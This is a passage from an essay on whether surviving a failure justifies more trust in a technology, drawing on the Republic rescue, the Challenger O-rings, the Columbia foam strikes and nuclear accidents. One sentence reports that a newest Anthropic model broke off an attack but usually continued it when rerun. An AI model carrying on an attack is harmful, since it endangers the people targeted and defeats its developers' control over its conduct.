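Sir Alfred Chalmers, the board's nautical adviser until 1911, told the British inquiry why he had left the rules alone. He thought the clean record of Atlantic travel made new rules unnecessary, that ships were getting stronger, and that more boats would clutter the decks. He also counted on wireless, but dated its spread to between 1901 and about 1904, well before Binns's call for help. He did not mention the *Republic* in his answer as printed in the inquiry's report.

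The timing is closer for the White Star Line, which owned both the *Republic* and the *Titanic*. Alexander Carlisle, one of the *Titanic*'s designers, drew up plans that left room for many more lifeboats and showed them to the company in October 1909 and January 1910. He recalled that they discussed lifeboats for five or ten minutes in about four hours of meetings. The company may have had the recent rescue in mind, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did. The *Republic* rescue probably confirmed a belief that officials and owners already held.

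Even so, the rescue was weak support for that belief. The *Republic* sank slowly on a busy route, with another ship beside it to take the passengers. The *Titanic* sank in two hours and forty minutes, and the first rescue ship arrived more than an hour and a half after it went down.

The *Republic* did justify more confidence in wireless. In 1910 the United States passed a law requiring it on many passenger ships, and in 1912 a wireless distress call brought the ship that picked up the *Titanic*'s roughly 700 survivors.

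### Damage that came to seem normal

Engineers can also misread a non-fatal failure, even when they have the damaged parts to examine. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened at NASA before the *Challenger* disaster and called the process the normalization of deviance. An organisation finds an anomaly that its design did not predict, studies it, decides that the risk is acceptable and carries on. When nothing terrible happens, people come to expect the anomaly and judge the next, slightly worse one against it.

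The anomaly was damage to O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to reach them, but after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one. They ran tests and concluded that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal, and the shuttle kept flying. In April 1985, gas burned through a main ring in one joint and damaged the backup. NASA responded by formally restricting launches, then waived the restriction for each flight that followed.

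Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, objected to how NASA had reasoned about earlier O-ring damage. On one flight, a ring had eroded a third of the way to the depth at which it would fail, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman pointed out that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong and the remaining depth could not be counted as a margin of safety.

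People also drew the wrong conclusion about cold from the earlier flights. On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying in near-freezing weather. The discussion focused on flights with damaged O-rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. When the commission investigating the accident included the undamaged flights, it found that rings had been damaged on 3 of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F (19°C) or warmer, and on all 4 of the flights at 63°F (17°C) or cooler. All 24 flights had returned safely, but none had launched with a joint near freezing.

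Vaughan found that most of the people involved followed NASA's procedures and recorded their reasons. This makes the problem harder to detect than corner-cutting. Some people did resist, including Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had warned his managers of a catastrophe six months before the disaster.

The pattern recurred with the foam that insulated the shuttle's fuel tank. Under the original design, foam was not supposed to break off and hit the orbiter, the part that carried the crew. It often did, and managers came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. According to ScienceBlog, foam had struck the orbiter on at least seven launches before the one that led to the loss of *Columbia* in 2003. If each strike carried the same independent risk, surviving seven would put the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the chance of losing a shuttle at about 35 per cent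 per strike.

Smaller pieces of foam had come off on most flights. Counting all of those as the same kind of failure would make the bound far lower, but small pieces are weak evidence about large ones. Investigators of the *Columbia* accident drew on Vaughan's work and concluded that NASA had repeated its earlier mistake.

Normalized deviance also limits what openness can achieve, because an operator that has talked itself into accepting a danger can tell the public everything it believes and still be wrong. Unlike a dishonest operator, it has no hidden knowledge that a leak or an inquiry might expose.

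ScienceBlog also describes research by Madsen, who found that NASA was better at cataloguing near misses and using them to improve its operations when its leaders backed up their talk of safety and stressed the importance of its projects. *Columbia* flew when the agency was reporting few near misses.

### What would make the confidence deserved?

Whether anyone should trust a technology more after a survived failure depends on facts that the survival does not reveal.

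The added confidence can be a mistake when luck, rather than a designed safety margin, prevented deaths. One test is to list what would have had to be different for somebody to die. For the airship LZ 4, the list includes the wind's direction and where the crowd was standing. Anthropic made a similar check after its newest model broke off an attack. It reran the model and found that the model usually continued the attack.

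The added confidence can also be a mistake if the operator has not removed the cause of the failure. Replacing the Space Shuttle's damaged O-rings after each flight did not fix the booster joint design that was damaging them.

Added confidence in a fix is a mistake unless someone has tested it in conditions that would have exposed the old fault. The formula for survivals applies here too. If a fault affects 1 phone in 20,000, roughly the rate reported for the Galaxy Note 7, engineers would need to see about 60,000 phones run without a fire before they could be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen.

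Finally, the next failure could take another form. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, argues that disasters in complex systems come from many causes acting together, each necessary but not sufficient. Some of these causes are mistakes that people made long before. A survived failure may mean that most of the causes of a disaster were present and one happened to be missing.

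The table applies these tests to three cases.

| | *Republic*, 1909 | O-rings before *Challenger* | Soyuz abort, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the margin designed? | Partly: wireless worked, but the slow sinking and the ship alongside were luck | No: the rings were not meant to erode | Yes: the escape system did its job |
| Was the cause removed? | No: ships could still collide in fog | No | Partly: inspectors checked the sensors, but the public account left out how one got bent |
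| Was the fix tried? | There was none | No: a new joint was still in development | Yes, on uncrewed flights, though these were a weak test |
| Could the next failure differ? | Yes: a fast sinking far from help | Yes: a colder launch | Yes: a fault during the return to Earth |

On these answers, the Soyuz abort justified some added confidence in the escape system, and less in the way the rocket was assembled.

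### Can distrust be excessive too?

Someone could object that these tests would rule out trusting anything. Sandman notes that after an accident, people look for earlier near misses and nearly always find some. They seldom check how many similar near misses were not followed by an accident. The history of O-ring problems looks damning partly because everyone knows it ended in the Challenger disaster.

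Sandman also thinks it can be rational to find near misses reassuring. Safety professionals believe they know roughly how many near misses there are for each accident, so they take more near misses to mean more danger. Most people don't know the ratio. If workers have "almost exploded the tank" hundreds of times and it has never exploded, they may sensibly conclude that those events were not as close to an explosion as they seemed.

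The workers also need to consider how often near misses happen. Suppose a plant has 300 of them in three years and no explosion. The chance that any one near miss becomes an explosion could still be as high as about 1 per cent, which at 100 near misses a year allows up to about one explosion a year. If the plant had only 30 near misses in the same period, the chance for each could be nearly 10 per cent, but at 10 a year that also allows up to about one explosion a year. The reassurance comes from the three years without an explosion, and having more near misses in that time adds almost nothing to it.

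Dow and Cutter found little sign that dwelling on danger makes people cynical when nothing happens, as officials may worry it will. Their study, described in Dillon's *Close encounters*, covered people in South Carolina who left their homes in 1996 for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. The unnecessary trip played only a minor part in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

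Too much distrust is also harmful and can lead to deaths. Germany began closing its nuclear plants early after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that fossil fuels replaced much of the lost power, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

The same tests can show that people have become too distrustful. Radiation doses around Three Mile Island were low largely because of a containment building that engineers had designed for such an accident. Regulators then required better instruments and training. Someone who looked only at that evidence could reasonably have kept more confidence in American reactors than the polls recorded.

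A later failure can take a different form, as it did at Fukushima. A tsunami cut off the power for cooling, three cores melted, and the containment leaked far more radioactive material than at Three Mile Island. The outcome at Three Mile Island in 1979 was good evidence that a strong building could contain an accident caused by a stuck valve, but poor evidence about how a plant would withstand a flood.
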